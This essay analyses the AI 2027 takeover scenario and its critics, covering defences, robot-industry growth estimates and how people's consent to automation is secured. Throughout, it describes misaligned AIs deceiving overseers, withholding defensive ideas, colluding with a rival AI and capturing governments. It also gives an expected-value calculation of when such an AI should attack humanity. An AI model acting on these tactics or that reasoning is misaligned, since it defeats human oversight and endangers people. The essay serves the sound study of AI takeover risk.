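To resist manipulation, people would use AIs that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on a phone. Buterin imagines a superintelligent persuader facing a person whose AI adviser is only slightly less intelligent. The story's timetable is too short to equip everyone, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

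### When the attacker designs the defences

In *AI 2027*, almost all the advanced technology of 2028 and 2029 comes from the AIs that are preparing to take over. This is Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He says he always imagined the leading companies and their AIs buying, merging with or crushing their competitors in 2028, although the story doesn't describe it. The marvellous medicines of those years would come from OpenBrain's AIs, DeepCent's AIs or systems derived from them, and no trustworthy superintelligence would be available to build the defences.

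The same reply applies to the loyal advisers. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo accepts that academics or small companies might work out in 2028 how to make a trustworthy AI of about human ability, but he thinks it would be too late. He also thinks Agent-5 might hold them back with regulations and distractions. DeepCent might have an AI clever enough to check Agent-5's advice, but that AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese adviser.

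In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could transform the economy, suggested a way to detect whether the AI was withholding good defensive ideas. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI to stop holding back.

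Kokotajlo doubts that people would draw the right conclusion. He compares Consensus-1 to OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders cared a great deal about preventing too much power from falling into a few hands, he argues, they would be testing better ways to govern the company and lobbying for rules to bind the whole industry. He says they aren't doing this, yet few people take it as proof of bad intentions, because there is no agreement on what they ought to be doing. Consensus-1 could likewise pay for many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Some employees would decide it was evil, but they wouldn't persuade enough of the others.

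Lukas Finnveden, another researcher on AI risk, thought the comparison unfair because OpenBrain has much more power over its AIs than the public has over OpenAI. He expected it to make a real difference if everyone at the company insisted on good defences. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said he had been imagining managers who trust Agent-5 and worry about China and terrorists, with only a few junior employees suspicious. His reply therefore depends on the committee's decision in 2027 to keep using Agent-4, and on the trust in its successor that follows.

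The replies barely cover how simple some of Buterin's defences are. Someone who doesn't understand an AI-designed vaccine can still test an air filter with a particle counter, and anyone competent can measure an ultraviolet lamp's output. An AI would struggle to sabotage millions of these devices unnoticed. It could more easily persuade governments to spend the money on weapons against China instead, or choose an attack that filters don't stop. Defences that people install before 2028, while they can still do much of the work themselves, would therefore be harder for it to undermine than those they order from it later.

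In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that showing one method of killing people might fail proves little, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any humans can describe. Yudkowsky made the same kind of reply about nanotechnology, and both replies are weak because the unknown method still has to be possible. But biology offers many more possible routes than a single manufacturing technology does, and defenders would have to prepare for all of them.

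In his own comment, Yudkowsky questioned whether people prepare in time. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions other AIs had encouraged, and why nobody had built it beforehand. This is a fair objection to the hope that defensive AI will naturally stay ahead. Buterin doesn't rely on that hope and calls for a deliberate effort, but his proposal requires governments to spend heavily on a danger that most people in the story no longer believe in.

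Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario and explain where it departs from *AI 2027* and how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by about 2035, even though political leaders trust them. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck explaining how anyone builds the protective advisers, because nobody knows how before 2028, and afterwards Agent-5 may already be undermining anyone who tries.

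### Rivals a few months behind

The defences would be more credible if a second company had a trustworthy AI of its own. Kokotajlo agrees that such a company could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack quickly enough. But he fears that an AI six months behind the leading AI would lose, because the leading AI would think of something it hadn't. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take more than three months.

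Davidson replied that six months matters little if a robot industry takes years to build. Whether he is right depends on how AI power grows. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that if every AI's power grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same. If power doubles every three months, a company six months behind always has a quarter of the leader's power, which may be enough to protect a city.

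If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio gets worse. Suppose each AI's power is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a date at which the formula would give infinite power. The formula describes growth that accelerates towards a limit, though no real process gets that far. Let the follower's T be six months after the leader's. The leader is 1.5 times as powerful as the follower when it is a year from its T, seven times as powerful when it is a month away, and about 27 times as powerful when it is a week away. With growth like this, a small early lead could decide the outcome. In the interview, Buterin called a sudden leap the worst case, because whoever made it first could find all the other improvements before anyone else.

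Software can probably accelerate in this way more easily than factories can. A follower might therefore fall far behind in intelligence while its factories and air filters remained nearly as good as the leader's. Those factories and filters would help in a war decided by production, but not much against a plan too clever for the follower's AI to foresee.

A second superintelligence might also side with the first, as the Chinese AI does in *AI 2027*. Finnveden expected several misaligned AIs to make such a deal and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would go to the humans instead. He argued that a single AI could expose all the others, and that people can offer it a reward backed by courts and contracts, whereas AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to believe one another's promises. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, answered that people couldn't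 enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they stopped being useful. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, and put the chance that they would below 50 per cent even if such an offer would prevent a takeover.

Even an untrustworthy AI could give people a useful warning if they could check it. For example, it could point to a hidden laboratory, and inspectors could go and look. But in the story, the warning would go to officials who already follow Agent-5's advice.

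### Whether a messy attack would still be worth it

Buterin thinks people only need to make it likely that an attack with engineered diseases would partly fail, because an AI that already holds a powerful position would then have good reason not to try. He doesn't claim that people would win a war fought with such diseases.

Kokotajlo partly agrees. He says real events will probably be much less tidy than *AI 2027*, which had to be short and simple, and that he can imagine a messy war. But he still expects people to lose it. Even if France protected its power grid and computers perfectly, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

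Whether the threat of a messy war would deter the AI depends on what it could lose. Let S be the chance that the attack succeeds cleanly, and count a clean success as worth 1 to the AI. Let L be what it can expect if the attack goes wrong and a war follows, and P what it gets by leaving people alone. It should attack only if

S + (1 − S) × L > P.

In *AI 2027*, people take up some land but otherwise hardly hinder Consensus-1, so suppose that P is 0.999. If S is 0.95, the AI should attack only if L is above 0.98. Even a 3 per cent chance that people would win the war would deter it, assuming that it would get everything it wanted if it won. This supports Buterin, and the patience that makes the AI in the story wait for years would also make it reluctant to gamble on a war.

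The answer changes if people are a greater nuisance. If the risk that they will one day build a rival AI lowers P to 0.99, they would need more than a 20 per cent chance of winning the war to deter an attack. Better defences could also help people build that rival, which would give the AI another reason to attack.

An AI that is deterred in 2030 can also wait and try again. Consensus-1 could use its influence over governments to get them to cut the budget for replacement filters, or to buy all their sensors from one supplier that it controls. This is partly why Buterin wants many separate authorities in charge of security. The people of *AI 2027* would have to set these up before they began to trust Agent-5, when most of them were more worried about China.

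## 2025 and 2026: how fast a robot industry could grow and do without people

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, about two years pass between the opening of the robot zones in 2028 and the attack in 2030. Any defenses, such as air filters or independent security forces, have to be in place by then. Whether two years is realistic depends on how fast robots and factories can make more robots and factories, and on when the industry could run without human workers, which might be much later. An industry that still needed people for one job in every hundred could grow very large, but it would halt if an AI killed them.

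### Where the doubling time comes from

Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain their growth rate in an appendix. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, and in their story growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1.5 orders is a factor of about 32. The new doubling time is therefore

20 years ÷ 10¹·⁵ ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

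At that rate an economy triples every year. Without outside trade, the zones would need about a year to double. Trade helps less as the zones grow, so they would need better technology than they started with to keep up the faster pace.

The authors list several things that grow quickly, from insects to an imaginary alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. The example closest to ordinary industry is a car factory. Tesla's plant in Shanghai makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons of cars. The authors have no weight for the plant itself, so they borrow one from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet. At the same weight per square foot, it would weigh

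365,000 × 4.5 ÷ 2.77 ≈ 593,000 tons.

So the plant would turn out its own weight in cars in about five months. The real time may be shorter, because a skyscraper needs a heavier frame than a low building. The paper concludes that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year if it had enough raw materials.

A car factory assembles cars from finished steel, battery cells, chips and tyres, but it can't build another car factory. The calculation leaves out the steelworks and chip plants that make those parts, the mines and power stations that supply them, and the firms that make the presses and welding robots. A ton of car is also much easier to make than a ton of chip-making equipment.

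Further arithmetic shows how much the omission could matter. It assumes, generously, that the Shanghai plant's output could become new factories ton for ton. The plant and its suppliers would then reproduce themselves within a year if the supplying plants and mines weighed up to 0.9 million tons, one and a half times as much as the plant. If they weighed nine times as much as the plant, it would take about four years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't estimate the suppliers' weight, and they call their calculation "quick napkin math".

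### Counting the whole supply chain

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does count the suppliers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables that list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war.

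The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. For a simple example with one product and invented numbers, suppose a machine industry makes $100 of machines a year and uses $50 of them to replace what wears out, leaving $50 for expansion. If the industry needs $50 of equipment for this output, its equipment can double in a year. If it needs $200, its equipment can grow by a quarter each year and double in about three years.

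With hundreds of industries, the calculation has to find a mix in which they all grow together and none runs short of another's products. In its standard form, the following has to hold for the products of every industry:

output = amount used up in production + g × amount in use as equipment,

where g is the growth rate they all share.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American methods could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. The doubling time would be 20 months if half the output went to people instead of growth, and closer to two years than one without fossil fuels. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no workers. If machines could do all the work, building those factories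 would be profitable.

This is much better evidence for a one-year doubling time than the weight of a skyscraper. It assumes AI that can do every job in these industries with robots roughly like today's, but it doesn't require superintelligence or any other new technology. Because the tables show industry averages, they can hide a dependence on one supplier. For instance, the most advanced chip factories all need lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. An economy that doubled every year would also have to double its capacity to make these machines every year.

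The one-year figure describes an economy that is already automated. Binder also uses a simpler table of 71 sectors to model how today's economy might get there. In this model, growth is much slower in the first years because existing factories mostly make consumer goods, few robots exist, and the machine tools for building more are scarce. Total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

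Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches similar conclusions, and *AI 2027* basically agrees with the treatment of the subject in an earlier Forethought report. Forethought's analysis, presented in the post *The industrial explosion*, divides the growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as in Shulman's account, and physical output could rise tenfold within a few years. If that took three years, output would double about every eleven months while people were still doing the manual work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and, with present physical technology, the whole system copies itself about once a year. The third stage uses nanotechnology.

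The appendix to *AI 2027* also cites two reviews of the economics, one by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and one by Binder's employer, then called Open Philanthropy. Both consider whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or around 30 per cent a year. At that rate it would double in a little under three years, about a quarter of the speed in *AI 2027*. Both assume AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy, so that the workforce can grow along with the factories. Epoch AI's review finds such growth plausible but warns against confidence, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

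### Converting the factories that already exist

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect a robot industry to get through its slow early years by converting existing factories. Like Shulman, they take the Second World War as their precedent. They guess that the conversion would go about five times as fast as it did then, but say they are very uncertain. In their scenario, *AI 2027*, superintelligences direct the switch to making robots, which then help to build better factories, until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own ore and energy.

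Scott Alexander makes the case for a fast conversion in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. His main example is Willow Run, a plant near Detroit where Ford was making a bomber an hour three years after the government's first request. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and a large company to draw on. A superintelligence would supply the talent, and Alexander expects investors and governments to supply the rest. He points out that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined, so it could have bought Ford. He suggests that if officials in the 1940s could do it in three years, a superintelligence might do it in one. Alexander says he is sceptical of this himself, though he can base his objection only on "vague heuristics".

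Going from three years to one is a threefold speed-up, and a fivefold speed-up would mean about seven months. Ford had to build Willow Run on farmland, equip it and train tens of thousands of workers. Much of the delay in such projects comes from design mistakes and poor scheduling, which a superintelligence could largely avoid. It could do less to shorten the time concrete takes to harden, or the wait for a large press that another firm has to cast and machine first.

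For comparison, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly ordinary engineers and managers could expand the industry on their own. It assumes that robots suddenly learn to do most manual work, so demand for them is nearly unlimited. Building a new factory would take at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant would take six to ten months.

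The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them went to humanoids. If demand took off at the end of 2027, they think the industry could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if the gear makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million only if things go unusually well. Their estimate leaves out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production in the later years.

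In *AI 2027*, the zones are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about six months after they open. Denain and Rivière would consider it a little optimistic to reach that rate in three years. Production in the story therefore grows about six times as fast as it would with a very good human effort, which roughly matches the fivefold speed-up in the story's appendix. But if these robots were humanoids of current design, carmakers would have to convert their plants in five to nine weeks, and the supply of reducers would have to grow 24-fold in half a year. A superintelligence might design a robot that needed fewer reducers, and the story doesn't say what its robots look like. Factories already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, so a million a month is impressive only if the robots can do difficult work.

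In wartime, production of particular goods can triple every year. Denain and Rivière find that American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, compared with 1.25-fold before it. Output of synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year, although it took four years to build that industry from almost nothing. But the makers of fighters and rubber could take metal, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy, as a small robot industry could. Once the robot industry was as large as the human economy, it could no longer rely on outside supplies and could grow only as fast as it could make everything itself. For that stage, Binder's figure of one to two years is a better guide than the wartime figures.

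Alexander relies on Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* for his robot numbers. Todd starts from production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, at around $100,000 each, and estimates that converted car plants could be making a billion a year in under five years. He assumes that costs fall by about 20 per cent each time production doubles, as they have for solar panels. The price would then fall to about $2,500 over the nearly 17 doublings from 10,000 to a billion. If each doubling cut costs by only 5 per cent, the low end of the range he gives for other industries, the price would be about $43,000.

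In a discussion of Todd's article, *How quickly could robots scale up*, one commenter guesses that superintelligence could reach a billion robots a year in about one year. Others point out that robots have more motors and joints per kilogram than cars, so they need more machine time, and that a billion robots a year might take ten times as much lithium as the world now produces. Todd accepts that the extra parts might halve output and says his figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. Even the best case in Denain and Rivière's plausible range, 10 million a year after three years, is a hundredth of Todd's figure of a billion, so people working without superintelligence would be very unlikely to reach a billion a year in five years.

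### What robots could do by 2026

All these estimates assume robots that can do the work, but Todd compares robots' dexterity to a toddler's. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière wrote that most humanoids couldn't do much useful work, and that people bought them mainly for research or marketing. Sales could therefore grow quickly without showing that robots were replacing workers.

Binder attributes robots' limitations to their software. He says the best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines can already do skilled work when a person controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated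 using robots. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

The discussion of Todd's article includes a similar example, a robot that students built from about $30,000 worth of parts. When a person controls it remotely, it can make coffee, empty a dishwasher, and wash and fold clothes. An AI that controlled the robot equally well could presumably do the same jobs.

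This is fairly strong evidence that better software would make existing robots much more useful, but weaker evidence that they could run an industry. A demonstration lasts minutes or hours, and people can repair the robot afterwards. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't go, such as inside a nuclear plant, where people will put up with a slow, expensive machine. In a robot economy, robots would have to work quickly for months or years and be repaired by other robots.

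### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026, when some commentators were claiming that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. According to a summary of Cotra (2026) in *Self-sufficient AI*, she thinks it could plausibly exist within five to ten years. In a debate with Timothy B. Lee, she put the chance of it happening within ten years at more than 50 per cent, while Lee put the chance within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

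Lee's caution comes from his experience of writing about robots. About six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship robots, simple boxes on wheels that travelled at four miles an hour, were delivering lunch. He wrote then that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that they took time to make reliable, needed people to maintain them and earned little on each delivery. He doesn't think they needed a technical breakthrough. Once a humanoid has all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, dependable ones.

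He also mentions Waymo, the driverless taxi company, whose software could handle 99 per cent of situations ten years ago. Reaching 99.99 per cent meant cutting failures a hundredfold, and nobody could predict how long that would take. Cotra thinks software was the main difficulty for driverless cars too. If so, a general improvement in AI could solve the problem for many kinds of robot at once, and Waymo's slow progress would be a poor guide to how quickly robots will improve.

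#### Hands

Lee thinks the hand is the hardest part of the body to copy. It contains many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots can use different senses, just as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for the limits of cameras.

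Cotra suggests asking whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If someone could, the problem is mostly cost, which tends to fall as production grows. Otherwise, nobody yet knows how to build one, and it is harder to predict how long that will take. Lee allows that poor hands might not matter much if robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Better hands would also be harder to supply in large numbers. Denain and Rivière report that the current version of Tesla's Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each hand. If other makers chose such complicated hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

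#### Breakdowns

Lee also worries about repair. The human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He accepts Cotra's suggestion that the cost and output of robots could follow a predictable trend once mass production began, but a robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor wouldn't be worth buying.

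Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker on $30 an hour and runs day and night. It would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it broke down every week, it would earn about $5,000 between breakdowns and could still be profitable if repairs were quick and cost well under that. If the first breakdown ruined it, the owner would lose about $25,000 per robot.

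A commenter on Todd's article compares robots with cars. An average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years, but one that ran for twenty hours a day would cover about a million. The commenter estimates that maintaining such a car would cost 2.2 times its purchase price. Todd had expected maintenance to cost less than a tenth of the purchase price each year.

An automated economy as a whole could afford a bill of that size. It would make the robots about three times as expensive over their lives, and Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth. Growth would therefore continue at nearly the same rate even if robots meant to last three years lasted only four months. If they lasted a week, their cost would rise more than 150-fold, which Binder's result doesn't cover. Neither Cotra nor Lee gives measured failure rates for current robots,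 which would help show how close those robots are to either case.

#### Unwritten knowledge

Lee's thought experiment about a chip industry without its workers concerned unwritten knowledge. Collier asked whether the profits from automating chip factories would be enough incentive to solve this problem. Lee thought routine factory jobs were probably already automated and people mainly fixed machines, so replacing those workers would save wages but not produce many more chips.

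Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI companies want, and trained staff are hard to find outside Taiwan. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable. But if the shortage is of expertise that is hard to write down, dexterous robots wouldn't supply it.

Companies have less profit motive to automate work further up the supply chain, where an obscure firm may make one chemical that every chip factory needs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover such work. Language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time because companies trained them on a wide range of text. She expects physical skills to develop similarly. Her argument is more convincing for common skills like driving a forklift than for a procedure that only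 a dozen people know. For those procedures, the AI would have to learn by trial and error, as she also suggests, and each failed batch of chips would delay it.

#### The last human jobs

Lee doubts that most companies will want humanoids. A simpler robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and lasts longer, and a person can put the box of parts next to it. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of a job while companies hire people for the rest. Because the remaining work would be scattered around the world, a small settlement of workers couldn't do it all.

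A robot industry could grow very fast even if people still had to do some of the work. Binder points out that if people have to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. If people do only 1 per cent of the work, output can grow a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven years if it doubles every year. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. He also has to assume that the freed workers can do the jobs that are left, some of which may need years of training or a move abroad.

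During those years, a hostile AI's industry might be many times larger than today's economy, but it would still need people. Binder's calculation therefore supports the growth in *AI 2027* better than it supports the date of the attack. The date depends more on Lee's last 1 per cent than on the doubling time, unless the AI is willing to keep some people alive to do the work.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the supply chain and track how that number changes. If it fell to thousands, an AI might be able to sustain itself with a few coerced or willing people. Lee thinks an AI society that directs human workers could exist a decade or more before robots could do everything.

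Robot production could plausibly reach these numbers in time for her forecast. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If output doubled every year, it would reach about 33 million in 2036. In *AI 2027*, factories would make about 46 million more robots by mid-2030 if output started at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every 7.6 months. Each robot could work more than four times as many hours as a person with a forty-hour week. If Cotra's guess is right and the robots are as capable as people, that many would be enough for an AI to keep itself going. So Cotra and Lee disagree much more about whether the robots would be good enough than about whether factories could make enough of them.

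Lee and Cotra would also look for different signs of progress. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if they weren't very good, because that would mean companies had found general substitutes for people. Cotra would count automation by machines of any shape. She also allows for microscopic machines, which could make the robot figures irrelevant, though Lee thinks they might take decades to develop.

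### If the build-up took ten times as long

The table shows how the dates in *AI 2027* would change if the robot build-up still began in mid-2028 but every later step took ten times as long.

| Event | *AI 2027* | Ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Robot zones open | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Mid-2033 |
| People realise that they are obsolete | Late 2029 | About 2043 |
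| Attack | Mid-2030 | Mid-2048 |

Growth ten times slower would still be a remarkable boom. A doubling time of 7.6 months would become 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, somewhat faster than China averaged in its three decades of fastest growth. Kokotajlo guesses that AIs could become self-sufficient about a year after they start building robots. At the slower rate it would take them about ten years, which would put the date close to Patel's guess of 2040.

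If the factories took longer to build, the United States and China could still sign their treaty in 2029, and the AIs would keep getting more intelligent. The AIs might use the extra time to invent faster ways of manufacturing, so the dates in the right-hand column are probably too late for a world that already has superintelligence. But the last jobs still done by humans could delay an attack even if the factories were finished on time.

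If the attack came in 2048, the build-up would span five US presidential elections instead of one, and even a 0.05 per cent monthly risk of exposure would add up to about 11 per cent. The AI would also depend on people to maintain its computers for much longer. Owners typically replace data-centre chips after about five or six years, so factories with human staff might have to replace all the AI's hardware three times before it could safely attack.

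## What AI 2027 and AI 2040 assume about human consent to automation

A robot industry that could double every year would still have to start from land, mines and car plants that people own. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the owners go along with it, and so do the workers, voters and officials who could have stopped the buildout. At least six groups have to consent, each to something different and for different reasons.

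The last column of the table shows whether people would still agree if the AI had no hidden plan and told them the truth. If they would, ordinary incentives such as profit are enough to explain their agreement. If they wouldn't, the story also depends on the AI manipulating them. These answers are judgements based on the plot, since *AI 2027* doesn't classify the consents this way.

| Who consents | To what | What secures it in *AI 2027* | Would an honest AI get it too? |
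|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Buying AI workers | Profit | Yes |
| Displaced workers | Building the factories | High pay and shares | Yes |
| Voters | Not stopping it | Handouts and fear of China | Probably, for a time |
| Governments | Waiving rules in the zones | Fear of China, growth, AI advice | Probably, during an arms race |
| Militaries | Removing people from decisions | Fear of enemy weapons, which the AIs encourage | Only in part |
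| Communities | Giving up land | Money, captured government and media | Doubtful |

### How the story secures each consent

In AI 2027, firms are the first to accept automation, and nobody has to trick them into it. In late 2026 OpenBrain starts selling an AI at a tenth of the cost of its previous one, and in July 2027 it releases another that works better than the typical OpenBrain employee. By then companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers. The AIs on sale sometimes flatter users or cover up mistakes, but they aren't plotting anything. Agent-4, which does plot, appears two months after the July release.

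OpenBrain's American rivals lobby for immediate regulation when they see that they can't keep up, but they fail because the president already backs OpenBrain. They object to losing the race, and would presumably object less if they caught up.

In *AI 2027*, the displaced workers who build the robot factories get very high pay and shares in the business. The scenario gives no figures, but the pay would have to be high because the government is also becoming generous to the unemployed. A carpenter who can live well on benefits has less reason to move to a building site and take orders through a pair of glasses. Shares would help keep workers there and give them a reason to oppose anyone who wanted to close the zone.

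In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments open the zones because each fears the other's weapons, and their AIs encourage that fear. The story doesn't say whether the AIs' first warnings are true, but by 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them. An honest adviser might also have warned the president that China could build such drones. The governments don't have to abolish regulation everywhere. Outside the zones, new medicines still go through the American drug regulator, faster than ever before but at a speed the story calls "excruciatingly slow".

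The armed forces are more reluctant. In 2026 the Pentagon's purchasing rules delay its use of AI, and in August 2027 the president wonders whether it is safe to connect AIs to the systems that command troops and weapons. OpenBrain assures him that the AIs are fully obedient. In 2028 the generals still dislike taking people out of decisions, but Agent-5's warnings about China persuade them to accept it. Commanders might also let an honest AI make some decisions that people make too slowly, such as when to fire at an incoming missile. They seem less likely to hand over so much, so quickly, without being misled. People could build the factories without handing over military control, but an army that still controlled its weapons could bomb the factories later.

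In *AI 2027*, the robot economy is spreading into places where people live by 2030, and it is growing too fast to avoid polluting them. This would have caused resistance earlier, but the AI Consensus-1 gets permission through money and its hold on governments and the media. People know by then that it could overpower them, so it is doubtful whether their permission still counts as consent.

The AI's deception therefore matters more for the later acts of consent than for the earlier ones. If someone had exposed Agent-5's deception in early 2028, the generals might have refused to rely on the AI, but firms would still have wanted cheap labour and unemployed people would still have wanted well-paid work. This fits the other ending of *AI 2027*, in which a trustworthy AI builds much the same factories.

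### A public that objects

In AI 2027, automation does not require public approval. Late in 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove, and the public regards AI as a plot by big technology companies to take people's jobs. After a whistleblower reveals the evidence against Agent-4 in October, 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress summons officials and executives, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. When China offers concessions in return for a pause, most Americans support negotiating.

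Partly because of the outcry, the government puts its own representatives on a committee that oversees OpenBrain, but the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest. It knows that AI is deeply unpopular, and it responds with job training and unemployment insurance while pointing to the booming stock market.

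The timing of elections also helps the government. The evidence against Agent-4 comes out eleven months after the 2026 midterms and thirteen months before the next presidential election. Americans can protest and respond to polls, but they can't vote out the president until November 2028, when the zones are already open.

So the story depends on active help from a fairly small number of people, such as investors, construction workers, generals and a president, and on everyone else failing to stop them. Opponents have to organise, agree on a demand and win over someone with the power to act within a few months, while the people who want automation can carry on with what they are doing.

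The public's change of mood in 2028 in AI 2027 is less convincing. About a year after most Americans disapproved of OpenBrain, people who lose their jobs are happy to be replaced because copies of Agent-5 in the government manage the transition so well. A superintelligence might be very good at working out how much money each person needs, but many people also get status and company from their jobs. The scenario could probably reach the same outcome without this change of mood, since the government has already spent a year ignoring a hostile public.

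### Land, zoning and the president

In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (May 2025), the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Kokotajlo what people would do all day once they had lost their jobs. Kokotajlo imagined them protesting, after which companies and governments would "buy them off with handouts".

Douthat, who writes about American politics, including local zoning rules on what people may build where, was more sceptical about the factories. He said a superintelligence might work out how to make a robot plumber, but it would still need land and supply chains, which would be controlled by "people like you and me". He would bet on five to ten years between the AI having the best design and large numbers of factories making robot plumbers.

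Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster. He asked Douthat to picture an army of superintelligences telling the president that they could transform the economy in a year if he cut the red tape, or in ten years if he kept the regulations. With China racing to do the same, he thought the president would be very sympathetic, and that the government would set up zones without red tape and help to find the money, raw materials and workers. Douthat asked whether it would do this even if plumbers about to lose their jobs were massed outside in protest. Kokotajlo said that was his team's guess.

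Kokotajlo and Douthat both think that ordinary rules and politics could slow the build-up by many years. The ten years in Kokotajlo's example match the top of Douthat's range. The two differ mainly over whether a president would remove these obstacles.

A president could override only some of the refusals that might block a special economic zone. He could open federal land and speed up federal permits, but states and cities control most zoning, and opponents could go to court. A zone also needs copper and other materials from countries whose mining laws he can't waive. In *AI 2027* the zones rely most on outside suppliers in their first months, so a port strike or a foreign export ban would do the most damage then. Money and diplomacy could overcome many refusals, but each negotiation would take time.

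Kokotajlo explained why a president would try by describing two countries that both have superintelligence. One keeps it locked away, while the other lets it design factories and weapons. After a year or so, he said, the second country would have better and cheaper products and fleets of stealth drones, and might be able to shoot down the first country's nuclear missiles. This is a good reason not to hold back alone, but a weaker reason to refuse when the rival offers to hold back too, as China's leader does in the story. OpenBrain's managers then give the president a different argument, that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, so an arms race can give a country a reason to continue whether it is ahead or behind.

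### Marcus's objection to the chain

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised inflated claims about AI, thinks readers find the whole sequence more believable than they should. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he argues that *AI 2027* works by vivid storytelling rather than forecasting, and compares its effect to the "Linda problem", an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described an outspoken woman called Linda who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Adding that she was a feminist made the claim seem to fit Linda better, but could only make it less likely to be true.

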